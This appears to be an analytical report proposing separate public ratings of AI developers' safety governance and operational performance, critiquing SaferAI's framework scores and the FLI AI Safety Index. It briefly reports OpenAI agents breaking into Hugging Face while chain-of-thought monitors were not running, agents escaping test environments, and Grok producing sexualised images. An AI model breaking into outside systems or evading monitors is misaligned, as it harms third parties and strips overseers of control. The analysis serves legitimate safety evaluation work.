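# Separate Public Ratings of AI Developers' Safety Governance and Operational Safety Performance

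## Two kinds of safety rating and the reasons to keep them apart

A safety rating is a public grade that an outside body gives an organisation for how well it controls the harm it could cause. Nuclear plants, trucking firms and nursing homes have received such grades, and a few groups now grade frontier AI developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest capability available. One proposal is to give each of these companies two public grades instead of one. A governance rating would cover its safety policies, who makes which decisions, who oversees them and what controls exist. A performance rating would cover observed safety results, meaning incidents, test results and how well safeguards work in use.

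SaferAI scores developers' published safety frameworks, the policies that set out how they identify, measure and limit severe risks. Neither these scores nor the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index separates governance from operational performance throughout, so most of the evidence on whether separation works comes from other sectors.

### What each rating would measure

An obvious item for a governance rating is who can halt a release. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board, holds that power on paper. Under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee can require safety measures up to and including a halt, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit release. Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the for-profit company's board. A rater could give credit for both provisions.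 But descriptions of the committee's power vary. OpenAI (2025) had earlier described an authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, and Fortune (2025) quoted the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, describing an ability to "request delays". A rater would have to establish whether the committee can block a release or only request a delay.

Another governance item is whether an independent party checks that the company follows its own safety framework. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes grading these frameworks from A to F and includes an indicator for third-party audits of implementation. A rater can settle questions like these from documents and interviews, without observing how any model behaves.

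Raters have to score performance items by observation. For example, if a developer runs a filter to stop its model from helping someone grow a pathogen, a rater could measure how often the filter fails in tests and in ordinary use. A rater could also ask how many serious incidents the developer's systems caused in a year and how quickly the company noticed them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy coalition that tracks OpenAI's restructuring, reports that OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible.

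### Structure, process and outcome

People assessing medical care faced the same problem decades earlier. In *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*, first published in 1966, Donabedian (2005) distinguished three things they could examine. Structure is the setting, including equipment, staff qualifications and administrative organisation. Process is how clinicians deliver care, such as whether they took a proper history or had good reason to order a test. Outcome is what happens to the patient, such as recovery, restored function or survival.

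Donabedian described weaknesses in measures of structure, process and outcome. Structural information is concrete and fairly easy to get, but its relationship to process and outcome is often poorly established. For example, hospitals earned accreditation mainly by complying with organisational standards, and in New York City it did not appear to be related to the quality of care. Judgments of process test whether doctors practise medicine properly, but they are less stable and less final than counts of survivors. Donabedian called outcomes "the ultimate validators" of care, but many things besides care affect them, they can take decades to appear, and a bad outcome does not show where the fault lies.

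Under this scheme, a governance rating covers mostly structure and a performance rating mostly outcome. Process is harder to assign because it falls between the two. A workable rule is to count whether a developer carries out a safety activity towards governance, and what the activity finds towards performance. For example, whether the developer ran its dangerous-capability tests before launch would count towards its governance rating, and whether the safeguards worked in those tests towards its performance rating.

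The structure, process and outcomes of OpenAI's committee became public in different ways. Its power to halt a release (structure) was public in 2025, but Kolter, citing confidentiality, declined to tell Fortune whether it had ever used that power (process). Not For Private Gain quotes his later testimony in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. The Hugging Face attack (outcome) then happened with the committee in place. The public does not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier containment failures. For Donabedian's reasons, one bad outcome doesn't prove the structure worthless, but a rater who had graded only the committee's formal powers would have had no reason to change the grade after the attack.

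### Indicators, rates and grades

Safety engineers sort their measures into leading and lagging indicators. A leading indicator is one they expect to change before harm occurs, such as the number of overdue safety repairs. A lagging indicator counts harm or failure that has already occurred, such as accidents. The distinction between leading and lagging indicators corresponds poorly to the one between governance and performance.

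HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, recommends one indicator of each type for every critical control at a hazardous plant. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, found that the guidance used the two terms inconsistently and that they covered three types of measure. For each type, the table gives an example for a plant alarm, an invented AI equivalent, and the rating to which it would belong.

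| Type of measure | Plant alarm | AI misuse filter | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety activity | Share of alarm tests done on schedule | Share of planned filter tests done before launch | Governance |
| Failure found by that activity | Share of alarms that fail when tested | Share of test attacks that get through | Performance |
| Failure in use | Number of alarms that fail in operation | Share of real misuse attempts that get through | Performance |

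The guidance uses the terms inconsistently for the middle row, treating a failure in testing as a leading indicator in some places and a lagging one in others. Hopkins decided that the label hardly matters so long as the measure shows how well the controls work. Performance grades for AI developers should therefore count test failures too, so raters need not wait for disasters before giving a grade.

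Incident counts also need to be divided by exposure, the amount of activity in which an incident could have happened. Spills and other losses of containment at BP's Texas City refinery rose 52% between 2002 and 2004, from 399 to 607. Safety probably did deteriorate, but if the refinery had also handled 52% more material, the rate would have stayed flat. CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics*, a chemical industry guide, therefore covers rate-adjusted metrics. For AI developers, exposure might be measured in conversations, or in hours that agents run with access to outside tools.

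Reliability is the degree to which different raters, or the same rater on two occasions, give the same grade to the same evidence. In one study that Donabedian reviewed, two judges sorted hospital cases into two classes. They agreed on 78% of the cases at first, and on 92% after they re-examined their disagreements.

Validity is the degree to which a grade measures what it claims to measure, and raters often test it by checking whether the grade predicts later outcomes. Reliable ratings are not necessarily valid. In another of the studies, people who worked in or knew a group of hospitals rated them consistently enough to produce a ranking. But 89% of the answers were "very good" or better, and little outside evidence supported them. At Texas City, the recordable injury rate was a third of the industry average before the explosion in March 2005. The rate mostly reflected accidents such as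 falls and crushings, and Hopkins points out that managers can learn almost nothing about the control of explosions from such figures.

Reliability and validity can also conflict. Detailed criteria help raters agree, but the doctors who ran the two-judge study refused to use them because they thought rigid rules would misjudge individual patients. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* relies on judgment for many of its criteria, so its scores may be inconsistent.

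### Who issues ratings, and for whom

Regulators, non-profits and commercial firms all issue safety or governance ratings. A regulator can often compel evidence and can use the grades to decide where to send inspectors. Non-profits tend to work from public documents and whatever companies volunteer. They rely on reputational pressure, and the rubric's public grades are meant to start a "race to the top" among developers. Commercial raters sell their assessments to people with money at stake.

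Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that users, policymakers, investors and insurers need to know whether promised safeguards exist. They propose giving independent auditors deep access to non-public information and labelling each audit with one of four assurance levels to show how much confidence its findings deserve. Ratings would benefit from a similar label, because a B based on published policies deserves less confidence than a B based on staff interviews and inspection of internal records.

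A hospital choosing an AI system mainly wants to know how the system behaves now, while an inspector wants to know which part of the organisation to visit. A single letter grade works poorly for the inspector, and perhaps for the hospital too.

### The case for two grades

A composite grade combines several component grades into one. Suppose a rater scores developers out of 100 and weights governance and performance equally. A company with 90 for governance and 30 for performance gets 60 overall, the same as a company with 60 for each. The first company's high governance score has offset its low performance score, and a reader who sees only the composite cannot tell. Donabedian saw the same problem in medical scores, since care can be good in most of its parts and still be disastrous as a whole because of a single vital error.

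Capping the overall grade at the lower of the two ratings would meet this objection to averaging, but it would hide which rating was low. The first company would get 30, and so would a company with 90 for performance and 30 for governance, though the two need quite different remedies. Composites don't have to be simple averages, and one of the hospital studies used combination rules that allowed for the all-or-nothing character of care. Raters who do average must also choose weights, which Donabedian considered arbitrary in his day. One scoring system he examined gave clinical records 2 points out of 107, and another gave them 30 out of 100.

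The gap between the two grades is also informative. Hopkins observes that a plant can keep to its testing schedule and find that much of the equipment fails the tests, or fall behind schedule while all the equipment works. HSE likewise warns that audits may verify that the right systems are in place without checking that they deliver safety. A developer with strong governance and poor results might have policies that nobody follows, controls that don't work, or better incident reporting than its rivals. Weak governance with good results might reflect luck, low exposure or a failure to look for problems. An inspector can use the gap to decide what to investigate first, but not to tell which explanation is correct.

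Separating the ratings might also limit the effects of gaming. Hopkins argues that once rewards depend on an indicator, people start managing the indicator instead of safety. Activity measures are especially vulnerable because a manager can improve them without lying, for example by shortening a training course and putting more people through it, whereas understating a failure rate takes some dishonesty. If he is right, governance grades based on counts of activity will inflate first, and combining them with performance ratings would inflate the overall score too.

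His contrast is weaker for AI developers, who can unintentionally miss failures because they are not monitoring for them. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning, did not run on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. A low incident count is weak evidence of safety when monitors are not running.

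Separate ratings can also be updated on different schedules. Brundage and colleagues would assess slow-changing areas such as governance and safety culture periodically, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor fast-changing system behaviour continuously. A composite rating has to follow one schedule or mix recent evidence with outdated evidence.

### The case against

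Two grades are harder to interpret than one. A buyer comparing a company with an A and a C against a company with two Bs has to decide how much each scale matters, because the rater has not weighted them. Newspapers may well report only the better-known grade or average the two. How serious these problems are depends on how readers use the grades. The rubric recommends seven grades per framework, on the grounds that a single score would lose important nuance, and that would give readers much more to take in than two grades.

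A deeper difficulty is that the two concepts overlap. Donabedian himself warned against simply separating means from ends, and preferred to think of an unbroken chain in which each event is an end to the one before it and a means to the one after. The week that OpenAI needed to trace the July attack to its own models is an observed result, so it belongs to performance, but it may equally reflect who was responsible for watching the agents and whom they had to tell. A rater could count it on both scales, which would then no longer be independent.

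The overlap also creates a dilemma for anyone who favours separation, because a second grade adds little if it nearly always agrees with the first, but frequent disagreement may mean that one of them is inaccurate. Donabedian describes a study by Makover that compared the quality ratings of medical groups with how closely the groups followed a set of minimum standards. The two generally went together, but the exceptions were marked enough for Makover to doubt one rating method or the other. A defender of separation would say those exceptions show why both ratings are informative. Deciding between these interpretations requires a third measure, preferably later outcomes.

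A developer's past outcomes are a poor measure of its risk of causing a catastrophe, because catastrophes are rare. If one developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 5% chance, the first has about a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years and the second about 60%. A clean decade is therefore weak evidence of which developer is safer, despite the fivefold difference in annual risk. Hopkins makes the same point about chemical plants, where fatalities may be frequent enough across the whole industry to give a meaningful rate, while a single site can go many years without one. For the worst AI risks, the governance grade may be the only usable grade, and a performance grade beside it could reassure people without good reason.

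Hopkins's remedy is to move back from the disaster along the chain of events only as far as the first event frequent enough to count, such as leaks at a refinery. For AI, that might be safeguards failing in tests or agents getting out of their test environments. This works if those smaller failures share causes with the catastrophe. When they don't, a frequent event can mislead badly, as injury figures did at Texas City. Similarly, the governance grade can stand in for missing outcomes only if good governance leads to fewer disasters, which can be checked in sectors where accidents, or at least near misses, are common enough to count.

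## SaferAI's scores for published safety frameworks

SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, runs the clearest example so far of a governance-only rating for AI developers. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by SaferAI researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), scores twelve companies only on their published safety frameworks, so neither good test results nor incidents affect the scores.

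SaferAI scored the twelve companies that had published a framework after promising to do so at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. Six others, including the French developer Mistral, had made the same promise but published no framework. Because they have no score, they look better in a table than they would if they were ranked last.

### How SaferAI scores a framework

The rating has 65 weighted criteria. SaferAI took them from an earlier paper, partly by the same researchers, that adapts risk management standards from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four dimensions, and each dimension makes up a quarter of the overall score:

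- **Risk identification** covers whether the company lists known risks, looks for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation** covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would show that it has reached the limit.
- **Risk treatment** covers security, safeguards against misuse, protection against models that escape human control, and checks that all of these keep working.
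- **Risk governance** covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them, who audits them and what the company tells outsiders.

Only one dimension has "governance" in its name, but all four grade written policy, so the whole score is a governance rating.

A framework gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. Zero means the company doesn't mention the subject, 50% means decent information with important gaps, and 100% means exemplary coverage. "We will" scores higher than "we may consider" because Stelling and colleagues want companies to decide what they will do before a risk appears, while outsiders can still examine the plan.

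One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored risk governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency. The team was unusually open in publishing its reasons for every score, over 100,000 words in all, so readers can look up the reasoning behind any of them. But the researchers discussed their disagreements until few remained, so their final agreement doesn't show how often raters working separately would have given the same score. This matters because choosing between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is a matter of judgment, and the higher rating doubles the score.

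### One criterion, from text to score

One of the 65 criteria is whether a company would stop if its safeguards weren't good enough. A full score requires a commitment to pause development or deployment until they are, a process for pausing before the risk becomes unacceptable, and a process for withdrawing a model that is already in use.

OpenAI's framework committed the company to "halt further development" at its critical capability thresholds but did not cover withdrawal. Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models and mentioned withdrawal as a last resort, but used weaker language about deployment. Meta promised to stop development if its safeguards failed, though only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so the promise might lapse if a competitor's model could already do the same. All three companies scored 50%. Google DeepMind scored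 10%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored 0%.

xAI's score is harder to explain. Its framework says that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". Stelling and colleagues call this commitment heavily hedged, yet it also earned 50%. Perhaps xAI gained credit because its framework covers systems already in use, which OpenAI's does not. Even so, a scale with no step between 25% and 50% will give some very different promises the same score, and it is hard to see any penalty here for xAI's discretionary wording.

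The criterion then passes through three layers of weights. It makes up 20% of its group, the group makes up 65% of the risk analysis dimension, and the dimension makes up 25% of the total:

0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.0325

The pause criterion determines 3.25% of the overall score, about twice the average for a criterion. OpenAI scored 50% on it, which contributes about 1.6 points to its total of 33. A perfect pause policy would raise the total by another 1.6 points, and deleting the policy would lower it by the same amount. No single criterion can have much influence on an average over 65 of them, even a promise to stop, which many people would consider the most important part of a safety framework.

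### The results

Overall scores range from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
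| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Best practice combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

Stelling and colleagues calculated the bottom row by taking the highest score any company achieved on each criterion and combining those scores using the usual weights. A company that adopted every leading practice would therefore score 54%, three times the median. In an earlier version of the study, Anthropic scored 35% and the combined score was 52%. The 2026 revision changed little else of importance.

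The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. SaferAI describes its criteria as aspirational because they hold a young industry to practices that others developed over decades. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies*, an early assessment, used an easier standard, the British government's suggested best practices, and gave Anthropic 82% and Google DeepMind 75%. Readers can therefore learn something from the gap between two companies on the same scale, but little from Anthropic's "failing" score of 34%.

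In risk governance, a framework combining the companies' best practices would score 75%, but the median company scores 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have long had board risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors. AI developers could copy these arrangements, but most haven't written any of them into their frameworks. In risk analysis and evaluation, even the combined best practices would score only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that some of the necessary methods may not exist yet.

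In that dimension, no company scored above 10% for setting numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as that fewer than 1% of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) should succeed. A performance rater could measure how often the safeguards fail, but would have to choose its own pass mark because it would have no company target to compare the result with.

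G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with a framework that SaferAI had helped to write. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but the arrangement is still awkward because SaferAI graded the framework against criteria that its own researchers had helped to develop. Even if the scores are unbiased, a company that takes advice from its rater learns what the rater rewards. G42 received 90% for having a management risk committee, while the next best company received 25%. It also received 90% for committing to annual external audits. Under the published weights, leaving G42 out would lower the 54% ceiling by only about 1.5 points, so the problem mainly affects G42's own rank.

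On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues treat as frontier developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. The leading developers may have something to learn from smaller ones. Or, as the researchers also suggest, companies further from the frontier, such as G42, may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

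### Promises and conduct

SaferAI scores what a company says it will do. xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but in July 2025 it released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports a model's tests and known risks. An earlier draft of the framework had also contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded them in cyber evaluations. xAI removed the thresholds from the final version, published in August.

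The score does not take any of this conduct into account. xAI received 75% for committing to tell the public about its risks, tying with Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft for the highest score on that criterion, even though xAI had just released a major model without the usual report.

The scores can also underrate a company, since one with careful internal procedures but a short framework will score badly. Stelling and colleagues accept this because they think companies should document these practices publicly. By their definition, a low score means that the framework, read literally, describes inadequate risk management. That definition is reasonable, but a low score doesn't establish that the company manages risk badly. They acknowledge that without independent audits, outsiders can't distinguish a careful company that publishes little from one that promises a lot and does little.

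A second limit is that SaferAI mostly checks whether a company describes a process, and can't judge whether the process is any good. A developer can set a capability threshold so high that a dangerous model never reaches it, or commit to outside audits and hire auditors who lack expertise or independence. Anthropic, for example, received 75% for promising roughly annual third-party reviews, although the reviews cover only "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had tested its safeguards on time without checking whether they worked.

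SaferAI read only the frameworks, giving up some breadth to make the comparison fairer. Its first round of ratings, in 2024, used everything a company had published, which favoured large companies that publish a lot. SaferAI also found model cards hard to score consistently because they vary so much, even between models from one developer. Nobody has yet shown that developers with higher framework scores act more safely. Stelling and colleagues explicitly assume a link between higher scores and lower risk, and leave the comparison of commitments with practice to later work.

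### Why Meta beats Google DeepMind

SaferAI scores Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the edition that SaferAI used for comparison, also ranked Google DeepMind above Meta. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) has the same order, with Google DeepMind third and Meta fourth, up from sixth.

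Most of the disagreement comes from what each rater reads. SaferAI compares only the frameworks, while the other two also take account of things such as safety research and model cards. Meta's framework has some strengths on paper. It sets out threat scenarios and the steps by which a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which earned Meta 41% for risk modelling against Google DeepMind's 13%. It also has a clearer plan for spotting new kinds of risk after release, which scored 63% against 10%. Google DeepMind's framework relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Stelling and colleagues conclude that the ratings complement each other because they measure different things.

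That is mostly right, but scoring one criterion differently could have reversed SaferAI's order. On the pause criterion, Meta scored 50% and Google DeepMind 10%. The criterion has a weight of 3.25%, so this 40-point difference adds 1.3 points to Meta's overall score relative to Google DeepMind's, more than the whole gap between the companies. If the researchers had judged the two pause policies equal, Google DeepMind would have scored higher overall. SaferAI's one-point gap therefore needs hardly any explanation, and the two companies are best treated as tied. The large gap in AI Lab Watch's scores still needs an explanation based on what the raters measured.

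### When the framework changes

Detailed ratings are hard to keep current because companies revise their frameworks often. xAI and Google DeepMind both did so while SaferAI was working on its ratings. In February 2025 xAI had committed to having outside teams test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give outside teams unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three internal councils that oversaw its decisions, and the new one refers instead to an "appropriate governance function". SaferAI lowered the scores on the affected criteria, but its summary of Google DeepMind still praises the company for the three councils.

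SaferAI's scores don't cover the biggest revision, which was to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. SaferAI gave 34% to version 2.2, which dates from May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect in February 2026 with a new structure: recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", regular "Risk Reports" and outside review of those reports. It also removed Anthropic's commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic issued versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 by the end of May, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the fifth version since the one SaferAI scored, took effect on 8 July.

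Under version 3.0, a fall from 50% to zero on the pause criterion would lower Anthropic's score by about 1.6 points, enough to put it behind OpenAI if nothing else changed. But much else did change, and the outside reviews might earn extra credit on other criteria. The contents of the Risk Reports and the Roadmap might earn none, since SaferAI scores the framework and not the documents a company publishes under it. Anthropic could therefore tell the public more about its risks than before and still get a lower score.

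A lower score also wouldn't show whether the change was for the worse. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, considers the Roadmap and Risk Reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also worries that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, though, GovAI thinks honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. SaferAI's method, by contrast, scores firm promises higher than hedged ones, so a company that admits it might not stop will score lower than one that insincerely promises to stop.

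Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic explained its changes at length, while xAI and Google DeepMind did not explain theirs. An explanation lets outsiders debate whether the company has learned something or is backing away from a promise, but it doesn't make scores comparable over time. SaferAI would have to score the old and new versions with the same criteria and publish the change for each criterion. Its 2024 ratings are of little help as a baseline because they drew on a wider set of documents.

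### Two other ways to grade commitments

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, by Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, appeared when few companies had a framework. It grades frameworks from A to F on seven broad criteria, whereas SaferAI uses 65 narrow ones. One criterion is credibility, meaning whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it. Others cover whether the company could realistically follow it and whether outsiders could check that it does. SaferAI largely avoids such questions about quality, though they are closer to what a worried reader wants to know.

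They also leave more to the rater's judgment. Alaga and colleagues suggested several ways to apply their rubric, including expert surveys and audits. An auditor with access to internal documents could probably judge quality better than someone who has only the published text. SaferAI's narrow checklist is easier for an outsider to repeat.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scores companies' publicly disclosed behaviour against a set of eight voluntary commitments to the US government. AI companies began signing these in 2023, and they cover matters such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. The 16 companies scored 53% on average, compared with SaferAI's median of 18%. Because the two ratings use different criteria, the gap can't show whether companies' behaviour is better than their written frameworks.

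This method would catch a case like Grok 4, because a missing report counts against the company. It still falls well short of a performance rating, because a company can earn credit for disclosing a safety test whatever the test found. The scores also depend on what companies choose to disclose. The average score for protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model, was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. Some of those companies may protect their weights well and see no reason to publish the details, but a rater who works from public disclosures has to give them the same zero as any that protect them badly.

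## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes its AI Safety Index about twice a year. The index is the best-known rating of AI developers, and it gives each company one overall letter grade that combines evidence about governance and results. The Summer 2026 edition is the fourth and most recent. It covers evidence up to 3 June, so OpenAI's grade does not reflect the Hugging Face attack in July.

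### From evidence to a letter

The index covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and three Chinese developers, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The institute's staff gather facts about each company on 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders test a model before its release. They draw on company documents, research papers, test results, press reports and their own 35-question survey of the companies. The staff sort the indicators into six domains but leave the scoring to others.

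Seven outside experts score the companies, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. Each expert reviews the evidence in the domains they know best and gives every company a grade from A to F in each of those domains. The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so one reviewer can base a grade mainly on test results and another mainly on incidents. The institute converts the grades to numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F in steps of 1.0, and a plus or minus changes a grade by 0.3. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

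| Company | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance and Accountability | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
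| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The institute appears to round down when it converts scores to letter grades. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ even though it is only 0.04 short of a B-. Mistral's five Fs and one D- would average 0.12 if every F were worth zero, but its overall score is 0.33, so some of those Fs must represent scores above zero. OpenAI's 2.28, near the boundary between C and C+, is a C in the institute's table but a C+ in its text.

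### What the six domains measure

Two domains clearly cover governance. For Safety Frameworks, the Future of Life Institute takes its four indicators from SaferAI's four dimensions, and SaferAI also supplied much of the evidence. The institute's reviewers do all the scoring, however, and give one letter grade instead of scoring 65 weighted criteria. Because the two ratings share indicators and evidence, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent ratings would be.

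Anthropic's grade in this domain rose to a B- from the C+ it received in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), even though it had since retreated from its promise to pause. One reviewer wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers liked the new framework's detail and its outside reviews, and perhaps these deserved more credit than the lost promise. The index has no published weights, so readers can't calculate how much the lost promise lowered the grade, as they can for SaferAI's rating.

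Governance and Accountability is narrower than its name suggests, since three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing and the other covers the company's legal structure and mandate. Reviewers look at conduct as well as policy. For instance, they thought Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

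The Risk Assessment domain covers how thoroughly a company tests its models and whether outsiders check the work. The institute's grading scale for it combines the quality of the tests (governance) with their results (performance). An A requires state-of-the-art evaluations and a model with no potential for serious harm. A company that ran excellent tests and found that its model was dangerous would not fit any grade well.

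Existential Safety covers plans, monitoring and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, so its grade mostly reflects preparation. Information Sharing covers what companies publish, which voluntary commitments they have signed and how they lobby. One of its indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Endorsement may indicate something about a company's priorities, but it has little to do with how safely the company's current products behave.

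### What counts as a current harm

Current Harms is the domain closest to a performance rating. The Future of Life Institute describes it as covering "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes". Four of its nine indicators fit that description well because they are scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests that outsiders can run on any available model. One benchmark, AIR-Bench, consists of 5,694 requests that a model should refuse. Z.ai's model refused 94% of them, OpenAI's 93% and Mistral's 40%.

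The other five indicators are a mixture:

- **Protection against fine-tuning** depends largely on whether a company releases its model weights, which would let users strip out the safeguards. This is a decision about release, though it affects how well the safeguards hold up.
- **Watermarking** means marking content so that people can tell an AI made it. For text, the evidence sheet answers "yes" for all three Chinese companies and cites a national standard that requires labels. A law is evidence of what companies must do, and the sheet gives no measure of how often their labels work.
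- **User privacy** covers default settings, such as whether the company trains its models on users' conversations, and whether customers can run a model privately.
- **Major incidents and responses** covers both what went wrong and what the company did about it.
- **Military use** covers a company's defence contracts and the limits it places on them.

Ratings should carefully separate incidents from companies' responses to them. In January 2026 xAI's Grok produced a huge number of sexualised images of real people, including children. xAI announced that it had added technical restrictions, but reporters then found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app. A rating should count the announcement under governance and the continued supply of images under performance. A reviewer who has to combine both in one letter grade can give credit for a remedy that doesn't work.

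The benchmarks and the incident record make up a small part of the overall grade. If a reviewer weighted all nine indicators equally, the four benchmarks would determine 7.4% of a company's overall score (4/9 of 1/6), and the incident indicator would raise this to about 9%. The true share could be higher or lower, since reviewers choose their own weights.

The institute acknowledges that the Current Harms domain is incomplete. It says that benchmark results probably understate the true extent of harm, and it plans to cover more kinds of harm in future. This answers the complaint that the domain leaves things out, but for anyone who wants a separate performance rating, its inclusion of policies is at least as much of a problem.

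### Meta against Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud

Readers can estimate separate governance and performance ratings from the index's published domain grades. Averaging the grades for Safety Frameworks and for Governance and Accountability gives a governance rating, and the Current Harms grade can stand in for performance. These ratings are approximate because the institute does not group its domains this way and publishes domain grades only as rounded letters.

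| Company | Governance average | Current Harms | Published overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.85 | 2.7 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.15 | 2.0 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.85 | 2.0 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.35 | 1.7 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.5 | 0 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.7 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

Meta received a C- (1.7) for its framework and a D+ (1.3) for accountability, for a governance average of 1.5. This is well ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but Meta is a full point behind both on Current Harms. The overall scores show only that Meta is ahead by more than 0.4.

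Rounding can't explain the reversal. If the institute rounds every letter grade down, Meta's true governance average is at least 1.5, while Alibaba Cloud's and Z.ai's are at most 1.0. On Current Harms, Meta's true score is below 1.0 and the other two companies' are at least 1.7. The reversal also holds if the other three domains all count as governance, with Meta averaging 1.1, Alibaba Cloud 0.5 and Z.ai 0.3.

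Meta's overall lead comes mostly from the weights. If governance and performance each counted for half, Alibaba Cloud would get 1.2, Meta 1.1 and Z.ai 1.0, which is practically a tie. Neither weighting is obviously right, and readers given separate grades for governance and performance wouldn't have to accept either.

Across the nine companies, the two columns agree fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.75, and Anthropic leads on both. Nine companies are too few to estimate the correlation reliably. The same panel also grades both columns, so some of the agreement may arise because reviewers who have just read a company's careful policies are more forgiving about its incidents.

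The more serious doubt is whether Meta's systems perform worse. The evidence sheet has no result for Meta's model, Muse Spark, on any of the four benchmarks, so its D- must come from the other indicators, unless reviewers penalized Meta for the missing results. One reviewer cited a $375 million jury verdict against Meta in New Mexico. The jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children, and Meta had asked the court to keep AI chatbots out of the trial. Part of its grade as an AI developer may therefore reflect its record as a social media company. Other evidence does concern AI, including allegations, which Meta disputes, that it knowingly let minors use romantic and sexual chatbots.

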